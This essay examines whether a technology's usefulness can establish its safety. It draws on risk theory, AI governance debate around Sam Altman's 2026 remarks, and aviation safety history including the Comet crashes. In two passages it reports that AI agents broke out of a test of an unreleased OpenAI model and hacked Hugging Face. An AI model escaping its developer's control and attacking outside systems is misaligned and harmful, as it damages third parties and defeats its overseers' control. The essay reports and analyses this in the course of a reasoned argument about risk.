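# Whether the usefulness of a technology can establish its safety

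## What the argument says, and the four claims inside it

Most everyday technologies kill some people, including cars, dams, medicines and household electricity. Societies keep them because they do far more good than harm. Aviation is the usual example. An airliner occasionally crashes and kills everyone on board, yet hardly anyone wants to give up air travel, and most passengers consider flying safe. Some people conclude from such cases that an occasional disaster is no reason to call a technology unsafe if it is useful enough, and they apply this reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence.

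In its plain form, the argument is that a technology brings steady benefits and now and then causes a disaster, that people put up with the disasters for the sake of the benefits, and that the technology therefore counts as safe enough.

For aviation the conclusion is true. It is harder to say which part of the argument makes it true, because people who argue this way often slide between four different claims:

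- The weighing claim: the benefits outweigh the harm, so the risk is acceptable.
- The acceptance claim: people keep using the technology, so they accept the risk.
- The record claim: people have used the technology for a long time without disaster, which shows that it is safe.
- The repair claim: usefulness brings money, attention and repair, so the technology becomes safe.

Only the weighing claim is about value. It relies on facts, such as how many people the technology helps and how many it kills, but its conclusion is about what there is good reason to do. Counting lives or dollars can't settle that without a view on how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The acceptance claim uses behaviour as evidence of what people want, and the record claim uses history as evidence of how dangerous a technology is. The repair claim is about cause and effect, and it can be true of airliners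 but false of something else.

### Safe, acceptable and tolerated

A technology is safe, as the word is used here, if its chance of causing serious harm is low enough. We judge this by estimating how likely the harm is and how large it would be, without counting the technology's benefits. Somebody still has to decide what chance of harm is low enough.

Engineers do not always use the word this way. Functional safety standards, the rules for safety-critical hardware and software, define safety as the absence of unacceptable or unreasonable risk, as Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues explain in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the benefits of taking it, so under that definition a technology could become safer merely by becoming more useful. This is awkward because a chemotherapy drug may be well worth taking for cancer and a terrible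 idea for a headache, yet it is equally toxic in both cases. It seems clearer to say that the cancer patient has good reason to take a drug that is not safe.

An acceptable risk, then, is one that there is good reason to take, given the benefits, the alternatives and who bears it. A tolerated risk is one that people live with, whether or not they have good reason to. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, drew a related distinction in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), where toleration also falls short of approval. In its usage, people who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of certain benefits, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further if possible. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is".

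Expected loss is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 200 people has an expected loss of two deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the use of "risk" to mean expected loss entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

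Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have appeared, measured in flights, miles or operating hours. No crashes in ten million flights is much stronger evidence that an aircraft type is safe than no crashes in ten flights.

Disasters also differ in whether they leave anyone able to recover. In 1963 water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people. The Health and Safety Executive lists it as the worst post-war accident in Western Europe. The deaths were permanent, but survivors could rebuild, look for the cause and design the next dam differently. An irreversible loss is harm that leaves nobody able to repair it, learn from it or try again, and human extinction is the clearest example.

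### Two technologies with the same expected toll

Two hypothetical technologies, A and B, have the same expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. A kills 1,000 people every year. B kills nobody in a normal year but has a 1 in 8 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, and 8 billion divided by 8 million is 1,000.

A and B also pose the same risk to each person. If A's deaths are spread evenly across the world, either technology gives each person a 1 in 8 million chance of dying from it in a given year. That is close to the chance of being killed by lightning, which the Health and Safety Executive put at 1 in 10 million. It called that risk negligible both because the chance for each person is very low and because lightning generally kills only one person at a time. The second reason does not apply to B, which would kill many people at once.

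After ten years, A has killed 10,000 people, and everyone would call its record terrible. B has killed no one, with a probability of about 99.9999 per cent. There is roughly a 1 in 800,000 chance that B has caused the disaster, but then nobody would be left to look at the record, so anyone who does look at it will find it perfect.

Ten clean years also do very little to distinguish B from a safer or more dangerous technology. A harmless technology is certain to have ten clean years, and one a hundred times as dangerous as B, with an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year, would still have them about 99.99 per cent of the time. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, ask how strong the evidence is when some unlisted kind of accident has not happened yet, and they answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. By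 that rule, a clean decade is almost no evidence about which of the three technologies one has, because it is almost equally likely with each.

Kaplan and Garrick also explain why the equal expected tolls mislead. They reject the idea that risk is probability times consequence because it equates a rare, huge harm with a frequent, small one, which they call "clearly not the same thing at all". They say a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers can be drawn as a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. A's curve shows a probability of 1 up to 1,000 deaths and zero beyond that. B's curve shows a probability of 1 in 8 million all the way to 8 billion deaths. The area under each curve is the expected toll, so the areas are equal, but the shapes are very different. For Kaplan and Garrick,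 the risk is the whole curve (or a family of curves, if the probabilities are themselves uncertain), and the average leaves out too much. The approach is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites them and likewise describes risk by the probabilities of the different outcomes.

This does not yet show which technology is worse. Someone who goes strictly by expected deaths has to be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example, a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Someone who follows the rule must choose the second, because its expected toll is half as large. Many people would rather avoid the bigger disaster, and critics think a sound rule should allow for that. Someone who accepts expected loss as the measure can also object that the figure of 1,000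 a year covers only people now alive. B's disaster would also prevent every later generation, and B is far worse than A if that loss is included in the severity.

B is a useful test for the four claims. People are still using it after ten years, so by the acceptance claim they accept its risk, even though they may know nothing about that risk. By the record claim, B is safe. Repair has not begun, because no accident has shown anyone what to fix. Weighing accounts for the 8 billion deaths only if whoever does it already knows the figure of 1 in 8 million, which ten years of use have not revealed.

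### How the claims come apart

A technology whose benefits outweigh its harm can still be unsafe, as chemotherapy is, and its risk may not even be acceptable. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to weighing total risks against total benefits because the totals ignore who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) describes a polluting industry whose economic advantages to Sweden as a whole exceed the damage to health. The neighbours bear all the health damage and receive a much smaller share of the money. Hansson would require a reason for exposing those particular people, and except in unusual cases the reason should be that the exposure is in their own interest. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, he argues that two risks with the same expected loss can differ in acceptability, since it matters whether people endanger themselves or somebody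 else to earn a fortune.

A strict right not to be exposed to risk would forbid driving through a town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply based on exchange. Drivers put one another at risk and each gets the use of a car, so the exposure can be fair if the whole arrangement works to everyone's advantage. This is a better defence of road traffic than comparing total benefits with total harms, but it applies to another technology only if the people put at risk also share in the benefits.

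Continued use is weak evidence of consent, because people may not know of the danger. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching in was not risky, so reaching in would have revealed nothing about his attitude to snakes. Other people know of a danger but have little say in it. The Health and Safety Executive observes that a dam threatens those who live close by, while people further away share the benefits. Staying in their homes is little evidence that the nearby residents accept the dam. People who know of a danger and can choose may still choose badly. Hansson cites an estimate that smoking has about a 50 per cent chance of shortening a smoker's life. That smokers go on smoking shows that they tolerate this risk, but not that they have good reason to.

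People sometimes argue that because passengers accept the risk of flying, they should also accept a smaller risk from another technology. Hansson calls this the sheer size fallacy in *Fallacies of Risk* (2004; excerpted on Judith Curry's blog, 2013). Comparing two risks can guide a decision only if they are alternatives in that decision, and nobody is choosing between airliners and AI. Besides, passengers accept the small risk of flying as part of a trip they want to make.

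The record claim also has a gap, because a good outcome may have been unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge that must carry a single, very heavy transport and has a 50 per cent chance of collapse unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the bridge holds, but the decision was still a bad one. A long series of crossings would be much better evidence than one, but some harm stays hidden however long the series. Hansson compares chemicals that each reach 1,000 people. One gives five people a liver cancer that is otherwise almost unknown, so doctors can identify every victim. Another raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent. That also adds five victims, but a hundred people would have had the disease anyway, and chance alone typically moves a count like that by nine or ten, so the second chemical's record shows no apparent harm.

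Air bags support the repair claim. Before carmakers introduced them on a large scale around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies representing people of many builds, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. Once in use, air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly in minor ways. Engineers then studied the accidents and made the injuries much rarer and milder, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This was easier because the injuries were frequent enough to study and mostly minor enough to tolerate in the meantime. Popularity alone would not have made air bags safer. Cigarettes had paying customers for generations, and in 2000 Hansson still called smoking the most important preventable health hazard in countries without famine.

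The record claim and the repair claim are also hard to combine, although people often make them together. Engineers learn from accidents, and a perfect record contains none. Air bags were becoming safer while their record was still poor, whereas B's record is perfect and engineers have learned nothing from it. Anyone who makes both claims about one technology has to say which failures occurred, what the engineers changed afterwards, and why failures that have not occurred yet should also be rare.

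### Why the question is live for AI

The argument has become pressing in late 2026 because AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the industry would learn from such accidents as aviation does, the Financial Express reported. In October he added that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, although Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he excluded "the really catastrophic risks".

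People who take up the question fall roughly into four camps. Some hold that large benefits justify tolerating some harm. Others think use and repair make a technology safe over time. A third, more demanding camp holds that developers must separately show that a system is safe before anyone uses it. The fourth focuses on failures that allow no second try, and doubts that experience with aircraft applies to them.

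## The view that large benefits justify tolerated harm

Refusing a technology can also kill people. If a city banned ambulances because they sometimes hit pedestrians, it would save those pedestrians, but many more patients would die because they reached hospital too late. People who judge a technology by its net effect start from cases like this. Because either choice harms someone, they want to compare the harms and benefits of each and take the option that leaves people better off. They can make this weighing claim without saying that ambulances are safe.

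Anyone who holds this view must decide how much risk a given benefit is worth. If a regulator picks the figure, it is unclear why everyone else should accept it. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the figure from the public's own behaviour.

### Starr's rule

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, a method they call revealed preference. Starr applied it to accidental death. He wanted criteria for national decisions about how much risk a large technological system may impose, and nuclear power was one of the cases he discussed. Otway and Cohen (1975) explain in *Revealed Preferences* that he assumed national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns in the deaths that technology causes, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction.

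Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. For something people choose to do, he took the benefit to be roughly what they spend on it. For electricity, he estimated how far national output per person would fall without it. About 35 per cent of American energy went into generating electricity, and energy use rises and falls with output, so he put the benefit at about $1,000 per person per year, almost a quarter of output per person.

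He then looked for a pattern. Miners in more dangerous work earned more, and their accident rate rose roughly as the cube of the wage. When he plotted whole activities, such as driving and commercial aviation, he saw much the same curve. If R is the risk that the public accepts and B is the benefit, his rule is

R ∝ B³

so the public accepts eight times the risk for twice the benefit, and a thousand times the risk for ten times the benefit. The activities also fell into two groups. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.

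Starr's third finding was that as driving became less deadly and more people took it up, its risk levelled off slightly below the ordinary risk of dying from disease. Because so much of the population drove, Starr thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgement" on how much risk the benefit was worth. Here he moves from what people have accepted to what is acceptable. On this reasoning, a new technology is acceptable if its risk is no greater than the public already tolerates for a similar benefit.

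The rule is attractive because its evidence comes from decisions people actually made, often with their own lives at stake, and because it gives planners a number without their having to judge what a life is worth.

### What happened to the numbers

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data, starting with the miners. Miners would earn something even in a job without danger, so their whole wage can't be payment for risk. Otway and Cohen estimated the basic wage for coal miners in 1967 at about $2 an hour and subtracted it. Risk was then roughly proportional to the remaining pay, not to its cube.

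If danger pay rises in proportion to risk, risk can still appear to rise with the cube of total pay. In an invented example, one miner earns $2 an hour plus 70 cents for danger, and another faces twice the risk and earns $2 plus $1.40. The danger pay doubles along with the risk, but total pay rises only from $2.70 to $3.40, a factor of 1.26, and 1.26 cubed is about 2. Anyone who looks only at total pay will conclude that risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

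The curves for whole activities did no better. A power of 1.8 best fitted the voluntary activities. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Using only the other three points, Otway and Cohen got roughly a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones, where Starr's rule gives 8 for both. Curves with such different slopes also cross, so the gap between them varies with the size of the benefit rather than staying at 1,000.

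Otway and Cohen did not offer the new exponents as better laws. Three points are far too few to establish a law, and moving any one of them changes the curve a great deal. For electricity, for example, Starr's benefit of $1,000 per person came from an assumption about energy and national output. Otway and Cohen tried dividing the gross product of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries by the population, and got about $100. They did not say which figure was right. Under a cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand, as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

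They also doubted that the falling death rate had much to do with the growth in driving. While participation in motoring grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so perhaps people took up driving because they could finally afford cars.

Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to the assumptions and the handling of the data, and that a simple mathematical law of this kind probably does not exist. They were fair to Starr, who had hedged his findings, and blamed later writers for treating them almost as laws of behaviour. They also kept two of his ideas in a weaker form, though neither gives regulators a number they could use. The benefit people see in an activity is somehow related to the cost they see in it, and personal control over a risk appears to affect whether they accept it.

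### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues took another approach and asked people directly what risks they would accept. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, made numerical judgements of how risky and how beneficial each of 30 activities and technologies was, and what level of risk would be acceptable.

The participants' judgements of existing risk had little systematic relationship to their judgements of benefit, although one would expect people to see large benefits in riskier things if society had already balanced the two. The participants also generally thought that current risks were too high, so in their view people were living with more risk than they had good reason to accept.

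The levels of risk that participants considered acceptable did rise with benefit. So the participants agreed with Starr that a more useful technology may carry more risk, but they disagreed that existing technologies had settled at the right level. Fischhoff and colleagues also studied nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people take it on voluntarily. These seemed to reflect two underlying dimensions, which predicted well how much risk a participant would accept in exchange for a given benefit. Even people who are willing to make such trades therefore care about more than the benefit and the number of deaths.

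This small study of one unusual group recorded participants' impressions, whereas Starr used actual deaths, so the actual risks could match the benefits even if the perceived risks do not. Participants can also say that driving is too dangerous without giving anything up. The same person may refuse to pay more for a safer car or accept a lower speed limit, and a defender of Starr would say that the refusal is better evidence than the questionnaire.

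### Whether tolerance is evidence of anything

Better data would not answer the earlier objection to the acceptance claim, that people may tolerate a risk because they lack knowledge, choice or power.

Accident records show the actual death rate, but people make decisions based on the rate they believe, and Otway and Cohen note that people are poor intuitive statisticians. A miner who thinks his pit is half as dangerous as it really is may take the job for half the danger money. An analyst using Starr's method would combine this low pay with the actual accident rate and conclude that the miner is not much concerned about the risk of death.

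The wage data also suggest that miners' choices were limited. In 1967, larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones and had fewer accidents. If miners were freely accepting danger in exchange for money, the more dangerous mines should have paid better. Larger mines may have paid more simply because they were more productive, but some miners may also have accepted lower pay and greater danger because nobody else nearby was hiring. In that case, their working at the mine would be weak evidence of what risk they found acceptable.

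Power matters most for the risks that Starr classed as involuntary. Airlines, manufacturers and governments set the safety standards for aircraft, so the death rate among households under a flight path may reveal the preferences of those institutions more than those of the households.

Starr's defenders have a decent reply. He distinguished between chosen and imposed risks, and the difference was one of his main findings. His rule also referred to benefits "real or imagined", so he knew that people could be mistaken. People also learn about a technology's dangers when it kills visibly for decades. By 1969 Americans had driven for more than half a century, had argued about it, and had some ability to vote for stricter laws. The death rate by then is at least some evidence of what they were prepared to live with. And if a government permits one risk but forbids a much smaller one that offers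 a similar benefit and gives the people exposed a similar choice, it should be able to explain why.

That reply works for cars, but it is much weaker for a technology that is five years old or one whose victims nobody can identify. Otway and Cohen add that technology changes society, so attitudes towards old machines may not carry over to new ones. Past tolerance seems to create at most a presumption that the harm is acceptable, and better information about the danger or the choices people had can overturn it. This is one reason some regulators set numerical limits on risk instead of inferring them from people's behaviour.

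### Users and bystanders

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that an unsafe technology will rarely make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt the people who use it. His argument does not require putting a dollar value on deaths. People would stop flying, for example, if it were too dangerous to be worth it. If they keep flying, they gain more than they lose on average, even though some of them die, so aircraft have not made the world worse in either case.

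The argument depends on how much of the risk falls on people other than the user. Let b be the benefit to the user, u the cost of the risk to the user, and e the cost of the risk to everyone else. The user goes ahead if b is greater than u, but the world as a whole gains only if b is greater than u + e. When e is zero, these tests are the same, and informed users will make the right decision on their own. Otherwise, the user gains and the world loses whenever b is between u and u + e, a range that widens as e grows. Suppose someone takes a trip worth $100 to him that exposes him to a risk he would pay $5 to avoid and exposes strangers to a risk they would together pay $200 to avoid. He is $95 better off, and the world as a whole is $105 worse off.

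Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. Garfinkel thinks an unsafe technology can do great damage only if it has a large externality. He contrasts bridges that might collapse, which mostly endanger the people who cross them, with viruses that might escape from a laboratory and infect people with no connection to it.

Even then, he expects such dangers to shrink, because a very unsafe technology is less attractive to its users and everyone has some reason to want the engineering fixed. He generally worries more about technologies that do harm while working properly, because there is no fault that everyone wants to repair. He makes an exception for disasters that come early and destroy our ability to modify the technology, for instance by killing everyone.

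One objection is that rivals sometimes want a dangerous technology because it gives them an advantage over each other. During the Cold War the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, although planners knew this made an accident more likely. One crashed in Greenland in 1968 without a nuclear explosion, but Denmark, whose declared policy barred nuclear weapons from its territory, had carried a risk it could do little to reduce. Garfinkel accepts that such cases are possible, but says three conditions must all hold: the technology offers its users a large benefit at a small risk to themselves, puts a large risk on outsiders, and becomes safer only slowly. Weapons of mass destruction meet these conditions unusually well. He finds it easiest to imagine AI accidents making the world permanently worse when the AI resembles such a weapon, and is less convinced by stories in which many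 ordinary applications gradually do the damage.

The argument also depends on users knowing the risk and being able to refuse it, so it has the same weakness as revealed preference. But it helps distinguish harm to users from harm to others. A man who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice is a user, and Garfinkel's defence applies to him if he knew how often such advice is wrong. Hugging Face was not a user in this sense. The agents that hacked it had broken out of a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The continued popularity of OpenAI's products is no evidence that Hugging Face thought the benefits were worth the risk.

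### Compared with what?

A risky technology can make bystanders safer if it replaces something more dangerous to them. The psychologist Paul Bloom bases his argument on this point in his 2026 essay *Death by AI*. He opens with Kit Kat, a well-known San Francisco cat that a driverless Waymo taxi killed in October 2025. The New York Times ran two articles about the death, but hardly anyone wrote about the cats that human drivers killed in the city during the same few weeks.

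Bloom thinks reporters and scientists keep asking whether AI ever does harm, when they should ask whether it does more harm than the alternative. People shopping for a safe car ask how a Honda Civic's record compares with that of other cars, not whether anyone ever dies in one. Bloom makes the same complaint about medicine. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, summarised four studies in which chatbots made medical mistakes or people misused their advice. Bloom thinks the findings are worth knowing, but he would want to see the error rate of human doctors before telling people to avoid chatbots.

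Bloom blames the mistake partly on vivid stories, which get too much weight, and partly on a bias towards the status quo. To expose this bias, he imagines a world where all taxis have always been driverless and someone proposes bringing in human drivers, who sometimes drive drunk or assault passengers. If the change would kill five more people a year in a city like San Francisco, he says that advantages such as new jobs would have to be substantial to make up for those deaths. He concludes that people who work to keep driverless taxis off the roads today bear some responsibility for the deaths those taxis would have prevented.

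The five deaths are hypothetical, though Bloom thinks the data favour driverless cars. If he is right about the data, the argument is strong. It avoids Hansson's objection to comparing flying with AI, which was that nobody is choosing between them. Passengers do choose between a Waymo and a human driver, and cities decide which to license. The argument also covers bystanders, since pedestrians have to share the road with one kind of driver or the other.

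The comparison shows that one option is safer than another, but both could still be dangerous. Bloom himself wants companies to fix the faults that accidents reveal, and mentions cameras under the taxis and less flattery from chatbots. The result also depends on the alternative. A chatbot may be worse than a good doctor but much better than no doctor, so it could be a bad choice for one patient and a good one for another. For the most capable AI systems, the alternatives include releasing the same system a year later, after more testing, which can be the better option even if the system already easily outperforms the human baseline.

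### Altman's version, and the limit he set

Altman made his remark about accepting "some bad things" in an interview with Politico's newsletter *Decoded*, published on 4 October 2026. Brendan Bordelon asked how Altman's outlook differed from that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival Anthropic, and Altman said he saw "a lot of daylight" between them. He gave both the technology's benefits and "people having the agency" as reasons for accepting some harm, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026).

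In *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, Sunil (2026) reports that Altman favours light regulation and admits that bad things will happen under it "as society figures out the resilience". He would not take a deal that ruled out every major hack, scam and misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He refuses to accept catastrophic risks, including "a serious loss of control to AI".

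Altman was arguing against letting a single company control the most advanced systems and decide how everyone else may benefit. He called that trade completely unacceptable, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*. Anthropic answered that its regulatory proposals apply only to the most advanced models, and repeated Amodei's view that rules should slow the companies building those models and leave smaller competitors with an advantage. The two companies' positions are closer than the interview suggests, since Altman had recently supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

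In these remarks, Altman said that AI's ordinary harms are worth accepting, but he excluded catastrophe and did not call AI safe. His position is more careful than the slogan about "bad things" suggests, but it needs a threshold for acceptable catastrophic risk. Nobody can show that an advanced AI system has no chance of causing a catastrophe, so refusing every such chance would mean refusing to build the systems. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman told Fortune in an interview that a 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. This leaves open whether he would accept a chance of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. Economists have built models of how much extinction risk a benefit could justify.

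It may also be hard to tell in advance whether a failure will be of the tolerated kind. The attack on Hugging Face was a hack, and Altman had listed major hacks among the things he would not promise to prevent. But it also involved AI agents escaping their developer's control. Altman did not go so far as to call that incident or the later ones a complete loss of control, but according to Mint, he told Fortune, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen."

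Several critics asked which bad things Altman meant. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reports that Adam Carlson, the founder of the polling firm Zenith Polls, said that talk of accepting bad things sounds insane if the speaker does not specify them. Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who listed tens of millions of lost jobs, mass surveillance, a mental health crisis among children, a financial crisis and mass extinction as possibilities. Altman had already excluded extinction. Lost jobs and surveillance are a harder problem for him, because AI could cause both while doing exactly what its owners want, and these are the harms that Garfinkel expects to last.

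Others questioned the benefits. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) objects that the harms have arrived but many of the promised benefits, such as a cure for cancer, have not. Future benefits should count too, but Altman's "orders of magnitude" is a forecast, and he gave no estimate of the benefits or the harms to support it. Marcus thought the gains would go to the wrong people, and paraphrased Altman as telling the public to "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

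Weighing benefits against harms cannot by itself settle who should do the weighing. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, rejected the idea that a few technology executives should decide for everyone else, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a similar complaint. Altman could reply that wide access gives the decision to millions of people instead of one laboratory. Those people can choose whether to use AI, but the patients of a hospital that somebody attacks with an AI agent made no such choice. Sunil reports that the week before the interview, Florida had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved.

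## The view that use and repair make a technology safe

A technology's death toll can fall as people use it, but weighing benefits against deaths treats the toll as fixed. From 1968 to 1977, commercial flying killed about one person for every 350,000 passenger boardings. At that rate, about 14,000 of the roughly 5 billion passengers who flew in 2025 would have died. The actual number was 387, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO.

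Supporters of the repair claim think that usefulness helped cause this fall. Because so many people wanted to fly, there was money to investigate crashes, and manufacturers and airlines had strong reasons to fix the faults. On this view, people should expect accidents from any young technology, including AI, and judge it partly by how its makers respond.

### How much safer flying became

Arnold Barnett of MIT and his former student Jan Reig Torra measure the risk in deaths per boarding, which tells someone holding a boarding pass the chance of dying on that trip. They include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures:

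| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade and fell about 39-fold overall. But in 2018–2022 the risk in the countries with the worst records was still 36.5 times that in the best group. The series leaves out some deaths that flying causes. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimate that the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide by the end of 2022. Their American figures suggest that passengers infected most of the victims after the flight.

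More recent data show further improvement. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. A single year is less informative because one crash can account for most of its deaths. In June 2025 Air India flight 171 crashed just after take-off, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million jet flights for 2025, but omits this crash because investigators have not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.11.

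Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) omits the crash for a similar reason. It counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, which killed more than 30,000 people on board. Only 31 of those accidents happened in the last ten years.

### From a crash to a repair

The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an airliner crashes to investigate and publish a report. The investigators look for the cause whether or not anyone is to blame. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that approves aircraft designs. The separation matters because the FAA's approval of the design may have contributed to the crash.

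Once investigators find a fault in an aircraft type, a regulator can order every operator of that type to inspect or modify their aircraft, and can ground the fleet until they do. One crash can therefore lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft that have not crashed.

Aviation also learns from failures that hurt nobody. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. Airlines also pool incident data. IATA says reports of GPS spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Airlines and regulators can work on that danger before it causes a disaster.

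The process often falls short of this description. Of the investigations that IATA examined from 2019 to 2023, only 63 per cent led to reports that met the treaty's requirements. The share was 78 per cent in North America and 19 per cent in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region. Poor investigation may be one reason for Africa's high accident rate, but African airlines also make a larger share of their flights in propeller aircraft, which have a higher accident rate than jets worldwide.

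### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. Its designers gave the pressurised cabin a larger margin of strength than any country required, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in Bozovic's *Remembering the Comet*.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended Comet flights but resumed them on 23 March, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 more. Britain then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

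Salvage crews searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras and had recovered 70 per cent of the wreck by the end of August, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Meanwhile, engineers at Farnborough built a steel tank around the body of another Comet and filled both with water. TIME's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how they pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure matched that of a flight at 40,000 feet, while jacks bent the wings up and down. They could put the aircraft through the strain of a three-hour flight in five minutes. Compressed air would have blown the cabin apart when it failed, so they used water, which barely compresses and left the damage intact enough to examine.

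After the equivalent of 9,000 hours of flying, the metal skin split near a window. Repeated pressurisation had weakened it until it cracked, a process called metal fatigue. The minister responsible told Parliament that the inquiry had found fatigue destroyed the Elba aircraft too (Hansard, 1955). The inquiry found no negligence, and it could not be certain about the cause of the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreck.

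The cracks on the piece of the Elba aircraft in the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* are around openings for direction-finding equipment in the roof, although people often say that the Comet crashed because it had square windows. The general lesson is the same, since stress concentrates at the edges of any opening.

De Havilland had tested a cabin for fatigue before the crashes, and it had lasted far longer than the cabins that failed. But engineers had earlier pumped the test cabin to a much higher pressure than it would meet in service, and this had made the metal around its openings more resistant to fatigue than in the cabins passengers flew in. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, and other manufacturers used what the investigators had learned.

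### Why jetliners are so reliable

If careful tests can mislead engineers in this way, it is puzzling that regulators can approve a new airliner before it has carried a passenger and usually turn out to be right. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, tries to explain this in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), where he argues that the official method could not produce such accurate predictions.

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of more than a billion flight hours between failures. A single test unit would need over 114,000 years to show this. Engineers therefore test parts for much shorter periods and rely on backups to make up the difference. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and an identical backup fails independently of it, the chance that both fail is

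1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

or 1 in 100 million, a figure that nobody had to observe directly.

The calculation goes wrong if something can disable both parts at once, which engineers call a correlated failure. If such an event has a 1 in a million chance of happening in the same period, the chance of losing both parts is slightly more than 1 in a million, about a hundred times the calculated figure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in 1982 and lost all four engines. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided below the ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

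Engineers can now add volcanic ash to the calculation, but they cannot know what else they have left out. Any test copies some features of the real world and omits others, so someone has to judge which ones matter. For example, testers fire dead birds from a cannon into an engine to find out whether it can survive a bird strike. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still argue about how many birds to fire, which species, and how fast. Small errors of this kind rarely matter in ordinary engineering, but they matter a great deal to a claim that something fails once in a billion hours.

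Downer answers that regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They look at how often similar designs have failed, check that the changes should do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change so little, a practice Downer calls design stability. For example, fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands, promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

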